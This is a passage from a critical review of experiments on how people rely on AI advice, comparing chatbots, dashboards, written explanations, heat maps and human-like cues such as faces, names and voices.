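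The researchers asked people how well the explanations had helped them grasp the influential facts, how well they understood the system, and whether they had learned over the ten tasks. The dashboard group and the two scripted chat groups did not differ significantly in their answers to any of these questions. The researchers also measured understanding objectively, by comparing the three facts each person named as most important with the facts that had most influenced the model. The LLM group did significantly worse on this measure than the dashboard group and both scripted chat groups.

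The study measured trust on three scales. Only one, on how understandable and predictable the system seemed, varied significantly with the interface, and the difference was between people who had no explanations and people who used the dashboard or a scripted chat. The scripted chats scored slightly but not significantly higher than the dashboard, so He and colleagues are generous in calling this partial support for their hypothesis that chat increases trust.

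The LLM group accepted the most wrong recommendations but did not report more trust in the system. Its trust scores were slightly lower than the dashboard group's on all three scales, though again not significantly.

People who found the explanations more useful tended to have a higher RAIR (a correlation of 0.23) but a lower RSR (−0.30). He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people a false sense of understanding. That fits these correlations, but so does the simpler possibility that some people are more inclined than others both to praise a system and to follow it.

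### When the chatbot has to find the answer

The loan model gave a verdict that people could accept or reject. At work, people also use dashboards and chatbots to find answers when they have none to start from. To study this kind of use, Figliè and colleagues had 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries answer three questions using a year of simulated factory data. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, retrieved information from the same data the dashboard displayed.

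In the easiest task, participants had to identify the day in May when the factory had consumed the most. In the second, they had to choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down, and a runner-up, by weighing how long each machine sat idle against how much energy it drew. In the hardest, they had to send three specialist crews to three machines, considering about a dozen indicators and choosing no two machines from the same family. The researchers rated the tasks' complexity at 3, 9 and 31 by counting the pieces of information needed and the links between steps.

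| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.933 | 0.857 | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 0.866 | 0.827 | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 0.470 | 0.502 | 380 s | 339 s |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close an answer came to the best one under the researchers' scoring rules. The first question has one right answer, but on the other two, a manager could reasonably defend a choice that lost points.

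Accuracy did not differ significantly between the interfaces overall (p = 0.188), but the chatbot's lead on the easiest task disappeared by the hardest, a significant change (p = 0.029). The lead itself is less certain. The main analysis estimated it at 0.077 (confidence interval 0.019 to 0.134), but Figliè and colleagues found no significant difference in simple comparisons within each task. Chatbot users were reliably faster only on the easiest task. Some of their speed may have come from pasting, since 29 of the 64 copied some or all of a question into the chat. Those 29 finished about a minute sooner on average than the others and were no more or less accurate.

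Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effects of complexity and practice can't be separated. A dashboard takes time to learn, and its users may have been catching up by the third task because they had learned to use it, not because it suited harder questions.

Chatbot users also reported a lower mental workload, though the gap between the two groups on the hardest task was less than half its size on the easiest. By the study's own estimate, chatbot users still reported clearly less effort on the hardest task, yet they did no better on it. Figliè and colleagues write in their discussion that the workload advantage disappeared as complexity rose, which doesn't match that estimate. Some chatbot users may have accepted a poor answer without much thought, and others may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a sound one. The accuracy scores combine the chatbot's mistakes with the participants'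 own, so they cannot be used to measure over-reliance.

The chatbot may have helped people with low self-rated data literacy the most. In that group, chatbot users scored 0.124 higher than dashboard users (confidence interval 0.035 to 0.216), while there was no reliable difference among the other participants. But the planned comparison of the chatbot's benefit at low and high literacy was not significant (p = 0.106). An overall test of whether the benefit varied with literacy was barely significant for accuracy and not significant for workload or time. The gain at low literacy therefore needs testing in another experiment.

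After each task, participants rated how likely they would be to base a later decision solely on the information from the interface. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.438), nor did they when the question added a second opinion from a colleague (p = 0.378). Chatbot users were more willing to rely on the information if they could verify it with another analytical tool (p = 0.009). Figliè and colleagues think this suggests that people want to check a chatbot against something else.

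These answers are mild evidence that managers don't regard a chatbot as an authority, but they concern intended reliance, not what people would actually do.

### Does cognitive fit theory explain the pattern?

Figliè and colleagues interpret their results through cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to make sense of conflicting research on graphs and tables. According to the theory, people solve a problem better when the way information is presented matches the kind of thinking the problem requires. For example, a line graph makes it easy to see whether sales are rising, but a table is better for finding the exact figure for March. With the wrong format, people have to mentally convert the information first, which takes effort and introduces errors.

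Figliè and colleagues extend this to chatbots, pointing out that a dashboard keeps many values in view at once, whereas a chat presents them one after another. A manager choosing machines for three crews has to keep several indicators in mind, and in a chat some of them are several replies back. The dashboard should therefore have the advantage when a decision involves many comparisons, which would explain why the chatbot's lead shrank.

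The result on the easiest task is harder to reconcile with the theory. Charts make it easy to find the day with the highest consumption, so the dashboard should have done better, but the chatbot was faster and probably more accurate. Figliè and colleagues suggest that the dashboard's advantage was too small to outweigh the effort of learning to use it. The other two tasks required analysis, which the theory associates with symbols such as words and numbers, so the chatbot should have done better, but it had no stable lead. The researchers explain this by adding that people may turn to visual strategies as analysis becomes more complex. With both additions, the theory could have accommodated nearly any result, so these data are a weak test of it.

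A simpler explanation is that the chatbot did some of the work that dashboard users had to do themselves. This saves the most effort when a single query settles the question, and less when the user has to decide how to weigh alarms against idle time, which the chatbot cannot look up.

### Where conversation helps

The best evidence in favour of conversation comes from research on how well people can find out what a model is doing. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared a chat system with a popular open-source dashboard, both giving access to a model that predicted diabetes. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with each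 interface. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a particular patient. Participants could also say that they were unable to determine the answer.

Participants did much better with the chat than with the dashboard. Healthcare workers attempted 86% of the questions with the chat and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard, they attempted 75% and got 66% of those right. If unanswered questions count as wrong, they got about 79% correct with the chat and 49% with the dashboard. The machine learning group got every question they attempted right with the chat, but only 62.5% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with the chat, down from 159 with the dashboard.

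People struggled with the dashboard largely because it was hard to navigate. They made nearly half of their mistakes with it on two questions about the most important factors behind individual predictions. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the factors themselves.

The design of Slack and colleagues' TalkToModel makes its answers fairly safe to accept. A language model translates the person's question into a formal query, and the system runs that query on the data or the prediction model and puts the result into a prewritten sentence. The language model can misread a question, but it doesn't write the answer, so it has little chance to invent one. In the loan experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 wrote its own replies.

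TalkToModel's success doesn't conflict with He and colleagues' results, because the tasks were different. Slack and colleagues asked people to report facts about a model, so someone who copied the system's answer would usually be right. A loan officer has to decide whether the model's prediction is wrong. Knowing that glucose drove a prediction helps someone spot a wrong prediction only if they also have some idea of how much glucose should matter.

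In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation helps people find a model's mistakes. They deliberately trained a model on too little data, so that it made odd predictions about hourly bicycle rentals, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants used the same dashboard, which charted how each factor affected the predictions. One group had an LLM chatbot to help them read it, and the other had a static page of questions and answers. They practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made predictions for new cases without either form of help.

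Both groups predicted the number of rentals more accurately than the model. The model's predictions were off by about 121 rentals on average, compared with 101 for the chatbot group and 98 for the static group. When asked to identify the conditions in which the model made its largest errors, the chatbot group answered 34% of the questions correctly and the static group 31%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. None of the differences between the groups was significant.

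Kruschel and colleagues argue that a larger sample would probably not change this, because the differences they observed were small. But with only 42 participants, even a small difference is an imprecise estimate. Working back from their test statistics, the chatbot group's true score for spotting errors could be about 13 percentage points higher than the static group's or 7 points lower. The researchers also suspect that people made little use of the chatbot. Since participants no longer had it when they made their final predictions, the experiment measured what they had learned from it rather than how readily they would accept its answers during a conversation.

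Rahman, Cowan and Desai write in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) that exchanges over several turns can improve appropriate reliance compared with static explanations, but they also cite research in which such exchanges led to over-reliance when the AI was wrong. Their evidence for the benefit is *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), in which Shuai Ma and colleagues describe an assistant for graduate admissions decisions that encourages people to explain their own thinking, identifies where its view differs from theirs, and discusses those differences with them. Ma and colleagues call their study exploratory and conclude that such an assistant could improve accuracy and make reliance more appropriate.

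This kind of discussion gives people a reason to defend a sound first judgement, unlike a chatbot that only explains the model's prediction. The evaluative chat from He and colleagues had a similar aim and did not achieve it, but it followed a script and never changed the prediction. Ma and colleagues' assistant can revise its suggestions during the discussion. That may make it more useful, but any improvement in people's decisions may then come from better advice rather than from the conversation. Researchers could test this by showing the revised suggestions to a second group that had not taken part in the discussion.

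## Does turning numbers or images into prose make wrong advice harder to reject?

A chatbot usually answers in sentences, and sentences may affect people even without a conversation. Researchers can test this by printing a short explanation next to a machine's advice, with no dialogue or persona. In some experiments, the prose replaces a picture of the machine's evidence. In others, it accompanies a table or chart that everyone can see. The two designs test different things, because people who get prose instead of a picture also lose whatever the picture would have shown.

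### Chest X-rays with a sentence, a heat map or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to check an AI system's findings on chest X-rays. The participants had learned to read such images but were not specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays, with some background on the patient and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time, according to three experienced radiologists.

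Participants worked through 20 cases with each of four displays. One gave only the suggested finding. Another added a heat map, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the system. A third added a written explanation from a model trained on real radiology reports, and the last added both. The researchers presented the displays as four different AI models, although all four used the same image classifier.

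Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. But when the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only the written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw the combined display, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heat map. Each display came with about six wrong suggestions, so the 7.3-point gap is slightly less than half an extra mistake per person.

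This loss may not show up in overall accuracy because only 30% of the suggestions were wrong. A drop of 7.3 points on those cases lowers overall accuracy by 2.2 points, and a gain of about 3 points on the other 70% is enough to cancel it.

The two gaps also imply that the combined display did about one point better than the heat map alone. So prose made wrong suggestions harder to reject only when it appeared without the heat map.

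It is less clear whether prose is worse than no explanation. Kayser and colleagues report this for one kind of case, in which the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was comparatively accurate. For example, a sentence might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia. In these cases, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system after reading the prose than after seeing the suggestion alone. Some of the study's effects lose significance after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

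Participants nevertheless liked the prose best.

| Display | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Finding only | 2.98 | 36.0 s |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 39.6 s |
| Written explanation | 1.85 | 42.8 s |
| Both | 2.05 | 43.1 s |

Participants also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate, on average, than the model with written explanations, though the two were equally accurate by design. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the prose because they overestimated the model behind it. Haste is a less likely explanation, since people spent longer on cases with prose than on those with only a heat map.

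### Poor explanations of right advice

Prose did better than the other displays in one situation, when a right suggestion came with a relatively poor explanation. In those cases, people with only the prose were 6.6 points more accurate than people with only the heat map, and 5.7 points more accurate than people with both. The three radiologists had rated how accurate each explanation was separately from whether the suggested finding was right.

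The benefit and the harm both seem to arise because the quality of an explanation mattered less to people when it was in prose. A heat map that highlights an irrelevant part of the chest can make a doctor doubt a correct diagnosis, while a poor prose explanation is less likely to. But when the diagnosis is wrong, that doubt would help the doctor reject it.

In this study, explanations of wrong suggestions were generally much less accurate than explanations of right ones, so noticing a poor explanation should usually help people spot a wrong suggestion. But the researchers picked cases to include plenty of explanations at every level of quality, so the balance between benefit and harm could be different in a hospital.

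The combined display helped most when an accurate explanation came with a correct finding or a poor explanation came with a wrong one. In those cases, people with both explanations were 7.1 points more accurate than people with prose alone and 4.5 points more accurate than people with the heat map alone. Kayser and colleagues conclude that people combined the visual and written cues. Plausibly, when a sentence mentions an abnormality in the lower left lung, the heat map shows the doctor where the system found its evidence, so a mismatch is easy to see.

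Participants' ratings of how useful the explanations were give this some support. When they correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated heat maps as more useful the less accurate the maps were, presumably because a badly placed patch of colour had helped them spot the error. This pattern did not appear for the combined display, so spotting misplaced colour can't be the whole reason adding the image helped.

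An older experiment, in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), also favoured combining text with visual pointing. People guessed whether a system had correctly answered a question about a picture, without seeing its answer. The combined explanations helped them more than explanations from a model trained to produce only text. The two models may also have worded their text differently, so the pointing may not be what helped.

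### The cost of checking a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a more general account of when a picture should help. They argue that over-reliance is often a choice, even if people make it without much reflection. People can accept a machine's answer with almost no effort, or they can check it and perhaps avoid a mistake. They weigh the effort of checking against that benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking sufficiently easier.

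Suppose a machine is wrong one time in five, and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking then raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. That is worth 10 cents on average if a right answer earns 50 cents, but a fifth of a cent if it earns one cent. A person who finds checking tedious may reasonably check in the first case but not in the second.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI, right 80% of the time, suggested one. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw the AI's path as a highlighted line on the maze, while others saw it as a list of directions beside the maze ("left, left, up, right" and so on). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the mistake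 in either form.

The comparison included 340 people, half given written directions and half given the highlighted line. In both the medium and the large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with the written directions. The estimated effect was 1.63 for both sizes, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) of 0.56 to 2.78 for medium mazes and 0.69 to 2.57 for large ones. These estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong answer about five times as high with written directions. For example, someone who accepted 20% of wrong answers with the line would accept about 56% with the directions. The intervals are wide, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

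In an exploratory analysis, people given written directions over-relied on the AI about as much as people given no explanation, at every level of difficulty. The highlighted line reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no reliable difference in the smaller ones, where people needed less help. As with the X-rays, prose is most clearly at a disadvantage when compared with a picture that makes errors easier to see.

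As He and colleagues did with the LLM chat group in their loan experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the written group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two forms, which weakens the comparison. Vasconcelos and colleagues' two groups came from the same online platform under the same entry rules, so a large difference between them is unlikely, though possible.

Other experiments in the paper support the cost-benefit account more directly. Raising the bonus for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance among 114 participants. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after the point where it illegally crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Few real systems could offer such a display, because a system that marked its own errors this reliably would have little need for a person to check its answers.

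People also valued the highlighted line more than the directions. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer for solving it with an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits for the line than for the directions. The doctors and medical students instead preferred prose to pictures. The preference may depend on whether people can tell that an explanation is saving them work. A line through a maze obviously does, while a coloured patch on an X-ray still needs interpretation.

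The written directions were also unlike most chatbot prose, because they gave no reasons and were not meant to sound authoritative. In addition, a path is much easier to follow in a drawing than in words. The experiment is good evidence that putting advice into words can make it harder to check, but it does not test whether fluent wording makes advice more persuasive.

### Adding prose to a prediction

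A language model's explanation often accompanies the figures rather than replacing them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 320 people. Participants saw a table of facts about a person and an AI prediction of whether that person would pass a school course or earned above a certain income. A quarter saw only these. The others also saw an explanation from GPT-4o in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, but participants could not reply.

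People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often with the neutral explanation than without one (p = 0.03), but they were not significantly more accurate. About the same share outperformed the AI with the neutral explanation (31%) as without it (30%). More persuasive language did not increase reliance further, although the researchers had predicted it would.

In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Marusich and colleagues suggest that accuracy may not have improved because people became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The lack of an accuracy gain is weak evidence of that on its own. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so if people had accepted 5 percentage points more of both right and wrong predictions, accuracy would have risen by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment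 of this size could easily miss.

The researchers also displayed the explanation word by word, partly to make people read it. The group without an explanation saw nothing comparable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prose from that of the typing display.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a more favourable pattern, in which people given explanations in ordinary language followed right advice significantly more often but did not reject wrong advice significantly less often. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time, and half of them also got explanations. Those with explanations followed right advice 74.6% of the time, against 69.9% for those without, and rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, against 40.0%.

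This counts against the idea that prose always makes wrong advice much harder to reject, but it does not show that prose is harmless. If people rejected wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations, the published confidence interval is compatible with a rejection rate of about 32% to 44% with them. Each person saw only four listings with wrong advice, which makes a modest change hard to detect.

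Extra information in support of a verdict can make people accept it more readily even when it isn't prose. In the same experiment, some participants saw separate one-word verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, in addition to the overall verdict. Showing these significantly lowered the rejection of wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%, and half of the people who saw them had no written explanation. The dashboard in He and colleagues' loan experiment had a similar effect without any dialogue.

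### Charts that seem easier to understand

Prose can also make people feel that they understand a model better. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts explaining the behaviour of different models, which predicted things like credit risk, heart attacks and faults in circuit boards. Each participant rated every chart twice, once on its own and once with a language model's written explanation of it.

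With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The increases were slightly larger among the 75 of 128 participants who passed all the attention checks. They were also larger among people who had less experience with tools for explaining AI.

Neither rating measures reliance, since participants had no recommendation to accept or reject. The researchers also asked participants only whether they felt they understood the model and did not test whether they actually did. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. Their analysis links nearly all of the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding, but this result is as consistent with an illusion as with a real improvement in understanding.

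The text also contained facts missing from the charts. For the circuit boards, it included an earlier study's finding that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The researchers had instructed the language model to include such improvements where available and to present the chart as a decision-support tool. Some of the extra trust may therefore be a sensible response to favorable information about the tool, and printing the accuracy figures under the chart might have had the same effect.

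### What a fair comparison would need

The maze experiment came closest to presenting the same information in words and pictures, because the directions and the line described the same path. In the chest X-ray experiment, the two forms carried different information. A heat map shows where the system found its evidence, while a sentence can also describe how severe an abnormality is, how certain the finding is and what else might explain it. Kayser and colleagues treat the accuracy ratings of the two forms as not directly comparable, because prose makes more specific claims and so has more chances to be right or wrong. These extra claims may explain some of the 6.2-point gap.

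More detailed prose can also help. Truss and colleagues cite radiology research in which written reasoning from a language model improved diagnoses compared with its standard output. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment of this kind. It gave 101 radiologists either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with the reasoning behind it. These formats differ in content as well as style, because the list gives a doctor other diagnoses to consider while the reasoning gives grounds for a single one. A difference in accuracy between them would help a hospital choose a system, but it would not isolate the effect of prose.

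Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of energy forecasts with language models as the judges, so their results are not evidence about people. Their design addresses a problem that also arises in studies of people. A text based on a model's data reveals some of that data, so a group with the text may know more than a group without it. The researchers therefore tested the text's effect only when the judge also had all the data behind it. They also included a placebo text to learn whether an explanation's content mattered or only its presence.

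A fair experiment with people could begin with a fixed set of claims, for example that the system suspects pneumonia because of a cloudy area in the lower left lung. One group would read the claims in a sentence, and another would see the cloudy area outlined on the X-ray with a short label. Other groups would get only the suggested finding, or the finding with a sentence of the same length that gave no reasons. The researchers would need to make the versions sound equally certain, randomly assign people to them, and include many more wrong suggestions than most of these studies did.

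Another group could read the sentence with an arrow pointing from it to the cloudy area. If this group rejected wrong suggestions as often as the group given the outlined image, prose would make wrong advice harder to reject mainly because readers have to find the evidence it describes. If this group still accepted more wrong suggestions, the wording itself would be the more likely cause.

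## Do human-like names, faces and manners make people follow automated advice?

Long before chatbots could write fluent prose, human-factors researchers gave decision aids a face, a name or better manners without changing the advice. These studies isolate the effect of human-like cues better than comparisons of a chatbot with a dashboard, which differ in many other ways. But the researchers measured very different things, from trust ratings to heart rate, and few counted how often people accepted wrong advice.

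### Good manners and bad advice

In 2004, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller published an experiment on the manners of an automated aid with no face or name. People diagnosed aircraft engine faults using the aid's advice, which was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The polite version waited patiently without interrupting, while the impolite version was impatient and interrupted.

Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) report in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* that people trusted the polite system more and performed better with it, although its advice was no more accurate. Good manners made up for some of the unreliability, since people worked more efficiently with the less reliable system when it was polite than when it was not. In some cases, bad manners reduced the value of the more reliable system.

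The polite system may not have improved performance for social reasons. An interruption takes attention away from a diagnosis whether or not it seems rude, so a badly timed alert from a plain display could do the same harm. A chatbot that speaks only when asked would be polite in this sense even without a persona. Overall performance also doesn't show whether people accepted more of the polite system's wrong advice, since better concentration could have outweighed any extra mistakes.

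### A doctor's photograph

Pak and colleagues asked 45 students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of whom had diabetes, to answer 30 questions about managing the disease. Each question came with a scenario that contained all the necessary information. Two-thirds of the participants also had a smartphone app that suggested an answer. The app was the same for all of them, except that half saw a picture of gears with the suggestion and half saw a photograph of a smiling young doctor.

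The app was right on 20 of the 30 questions and made its first mistake on the eighth. Participants could agree with its suggestion, disagree and choose another answer, or first peek at the alternatives, which lost them 30 seconds. After each question they learned the correct answer. The researchers scored reliance as 1 for disagreeing at once, 2 for disagreeing after a peek, 3 for agreeing after a peek, and 4 for agreeing at once.

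| | Younger, gears | Younger, doctor | Older, gears | Older, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the app (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Reliance score (1 to 4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Correct answers | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |
| Time per question | 43 s | 27 s | 78 s | 76 s |

The doctor's photograph raised the reliance score significantly, with no detectable difference between the age groups, but it raised trust only among the younger participants. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the photograph had no effect on older people.

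Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two pictures. This doesn't rule out an increase in over-reliance, because Pak and colleagues did not report agreement separately for right and wrong suggestions. The reliance score also combines agreement and checking, so it could rise because people accepted more suggestions or because they checked less before accepting the same ones.

The researchers write in their discussion that people answered faster with the doctor than with the gears, but their statistical test found a significant difference only between the doctor and no aid. The younger group's times do look far apart, and quicker answers would fit with less checking, but the experiment doesn't show whether people checked less.

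It's also unclear whether people responded to the picture because it showed a human or because it showed a doctor. A medical professional suggests expertise in a way that gears don't. The username on Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's forum post also suggested expertise. A photograph of someone with no apparent medical training would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### A self-driving car called Iris

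In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third group had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice that explained the car's features and what was about to happen. The experimenter gave the second group these explanations from nearly the same script.

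After a first drive, participants rated how safe they felt, how confident they were in the car and how willing they were to give it control. The two self-driving groups did not differ significantly on these ratings (p = 0.14). On a second drive, another vehicle hit the participants' car in a nearly unavoidable collision. People with Iris showed a smaller rise in heart rate and looked less startled, and the researchers combined these reactions into a measure of "behavioral" trust. The Iris group scored 0.68 standard deviations higher on this measure, a fairly large effect.

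Waytz and colleagues then averaged the ratings and the reactions into an overall trust score, which was significantly higher for Iris. They write in their discussion that people reported more trust in Iris than in the nameless car, but the ratings alone do not establish this. Later researchers have repeated the claim, including Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*.

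The measure of behavioural trust does not show reliance either. Staying calm in a crash may reflect confidence in the car, but it is not a decision to accept or reject anything the car did. In the experiment, the other driver caused the crash and participants could do little about it. A better test would have had the car begin to make a dangerous mistake that an alert driver could correct, and then compared how quickly each group took over.

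People blamed the car named Iris less than the nameless car. That was reasonable because neither car was at fault. If people also excuse a human-like system for its own mistakes, they may be slower to stop relying on it.

### Trust that outlasts reliability

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments on how people react to repeated mistakes. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (a computer-generated character) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. The researchers found that the more human-like advisers had greater "trust resilience", meaning that people's trust in them was harder to break down. Greater uncertainty magnified the effect.

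Trust resilience, meaning trust that survives errors, is useful when an error is isolated but harmful when it is the first sign that an aid has become less accurate than the person using it. Suppose someone working alone gets 60% of decisions right, and an aid that is normally right 90% of the time makes an isolated mistake. If the person stops using it, they will lose about 30 right answers over the next hundred decisions. But if the mistake came from a faulty update that cut the aid's accuracy to 30%, they will lose about 30 right answers over the same period by continuing to follow it.

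The advisers in *Almost Human* were getting worse, so people whose trust held up were slower to adjust it to the facts. They may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed and forgiven them. Pointing out mistakes more clearly would help people who had missed them, but might do little for people who had already forgiven them.

When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared. This suggests that a plain computer that tries to repair trust this way can keep it about as well as one that looks human.

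In a later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, received a recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell in four stages from 100% to 0%. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but the study found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

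Each participant saw all four advisers, so if the words were evenly divided, there were only six for each adviser at each level of reliability. That may be too few for people to form a separate opinion of each one. Seeing the advisers side by side could also have made it obvious that they were all failing together. The replication is a reason to doubt that trust resilience appears in every setting, but it doesn't overturn the original result.

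### Do people forgive a machine less easily?

One explanation for trust resilience is that people expect a plain machine to be nearly perfect, an expectation human-factors researchers call a perfect automation schema. A calculator seems broken after one wrong sum, but people expect a colleague to make a mistake now and then. On this account, a human-like appearance lowers the standard, so an error surprises people less.

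Making machines more human-like could correct a bias if people abandon plain ones too readily. Pak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people under-used automated aids as accurate as themselves, even when a wrong answer was costly. They suggest that human-like design may be useful where people neglect a reasonably reliable aid. But the same design would also encourage people to follow an unreliable aid, and it doesn't help them tell whether an aid is reliable.

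Monteith (2026), a review of chatbots and mental health, cites research in which people lost less trust after a failure if the chatbot was human-like. It also cites research in which failures of human-like products left people feeling rejected and more upset than failures of ordinary products did. Angry customers may also judge a company more harshly if its chatbot seems human.

These results may differ because the systems failed in different ways. People expect human advisers to make some wrong recommendations, so they may forgive a human-like system that does the same. But almost anyone can understand a simple complaint, so a chatbot's failure to do so is more jarring when it has a human-like manner. No experiment described here compared both kinds of failure in the same system, so this is only a possible explanation.

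Carter and colleagues propose a simpler account, in which trust depends on how well people can predict a system's errors. A human-like appearance may raise expectations at first, but experience soon corrects them. They cite a study in which novices trusted a robot more if it moved its head like a person, until they learned what it could do. If this account is right, human-like cues will matter most to new users and to people who never find out whether the advice was right, including many who ask chatbots factual questions.

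### Telling good advice from bad

Carter and colleagues tested whether human-like cues affect people's ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. They asked 98 students to identify the type and heading of 96 ships seen through a simulated periscope, and analysed the results of 93 of the students. An aid called SAM suggested an answer for each ship and was right half the time overall. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Participants knew in advance that SAM was less reliable in poor visibility, and learned after each ship whether their own answer was correct.

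SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. It always had an adult man's voice, which spoke in a monotone, with random changes in pitch, or with meaningful ones. In the meaningful version, the pitch rose, as in a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

The researchers used d′ (d-prime) to measure how well people told right advice from wrong. It compares how often people accepted each. A score of zero means they accepted both equally often. A score of 3 could mean they accepted 93% of right suggestions and 7% of wrong ones.

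| Version of SAM | d′ |
|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 |
| Humanoid robot | 3.06 |
| Monotone voice | 2.06 |
| Random pitch changes | 2.16 |
| Meaningful pitch changes | 4.54 |

The humanoid appearance made no detectable difference to how well people distinguished right from wrong advice (d′), and average trust was 4.93 with either appearance. People rated the voice with random pitch changes as more human-like than the monotone, but it did not help them make this distinction either, whereas the meaningful pitch changes helped a great deal.

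The comparison of appearances is a weak test of human-like design because both versions had a man's name and voice, and participants rated the robot as no more human-like than the lens. Carter and colleagues state in their abstract that people saw the robot as more human-like, but this comes from a follow-up survey of 17 people who saw both images. The meaningful voice helped because, like the colour change in Vasconcelos and colleagues' smallest maze experiment, it marked wrong suggestions more reliably than most real systems could, and participants had practised recognising the signal.

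*Do not fear your robot overlords* tested whether a robot's appearance affects how readily people absorb false information from it. In two experiments, participants watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted the robot. Disliking or distrusting a source may therefore offer little protection against its mistakes.

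*Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which students saw the opinions of one to four fictional participants in a text box, beside a stick figure, or from a fully animated character. The students rated the animated character as the most trustworthy and competent but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, conformed most to the opinions in the text box. The experiment measured conformity with supposed fellow participants, so the result may not apply to advice from a machine.

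People may also follow bad advice so readily that a human-like appearance adds little. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions under uncertainty, then received random recommendations from AI agents. Although the agents had introduced themselves as fallible, participants often reversed their choices when an agent disagreed. In the second experiment, human-like social interaction raised trust modestly, largely regardless of whether the agent looked human. Like the results on manners and trust repair, this suggests that an adviser's behaviour may matter more than its appearance.

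### How large and consistent are the effects?

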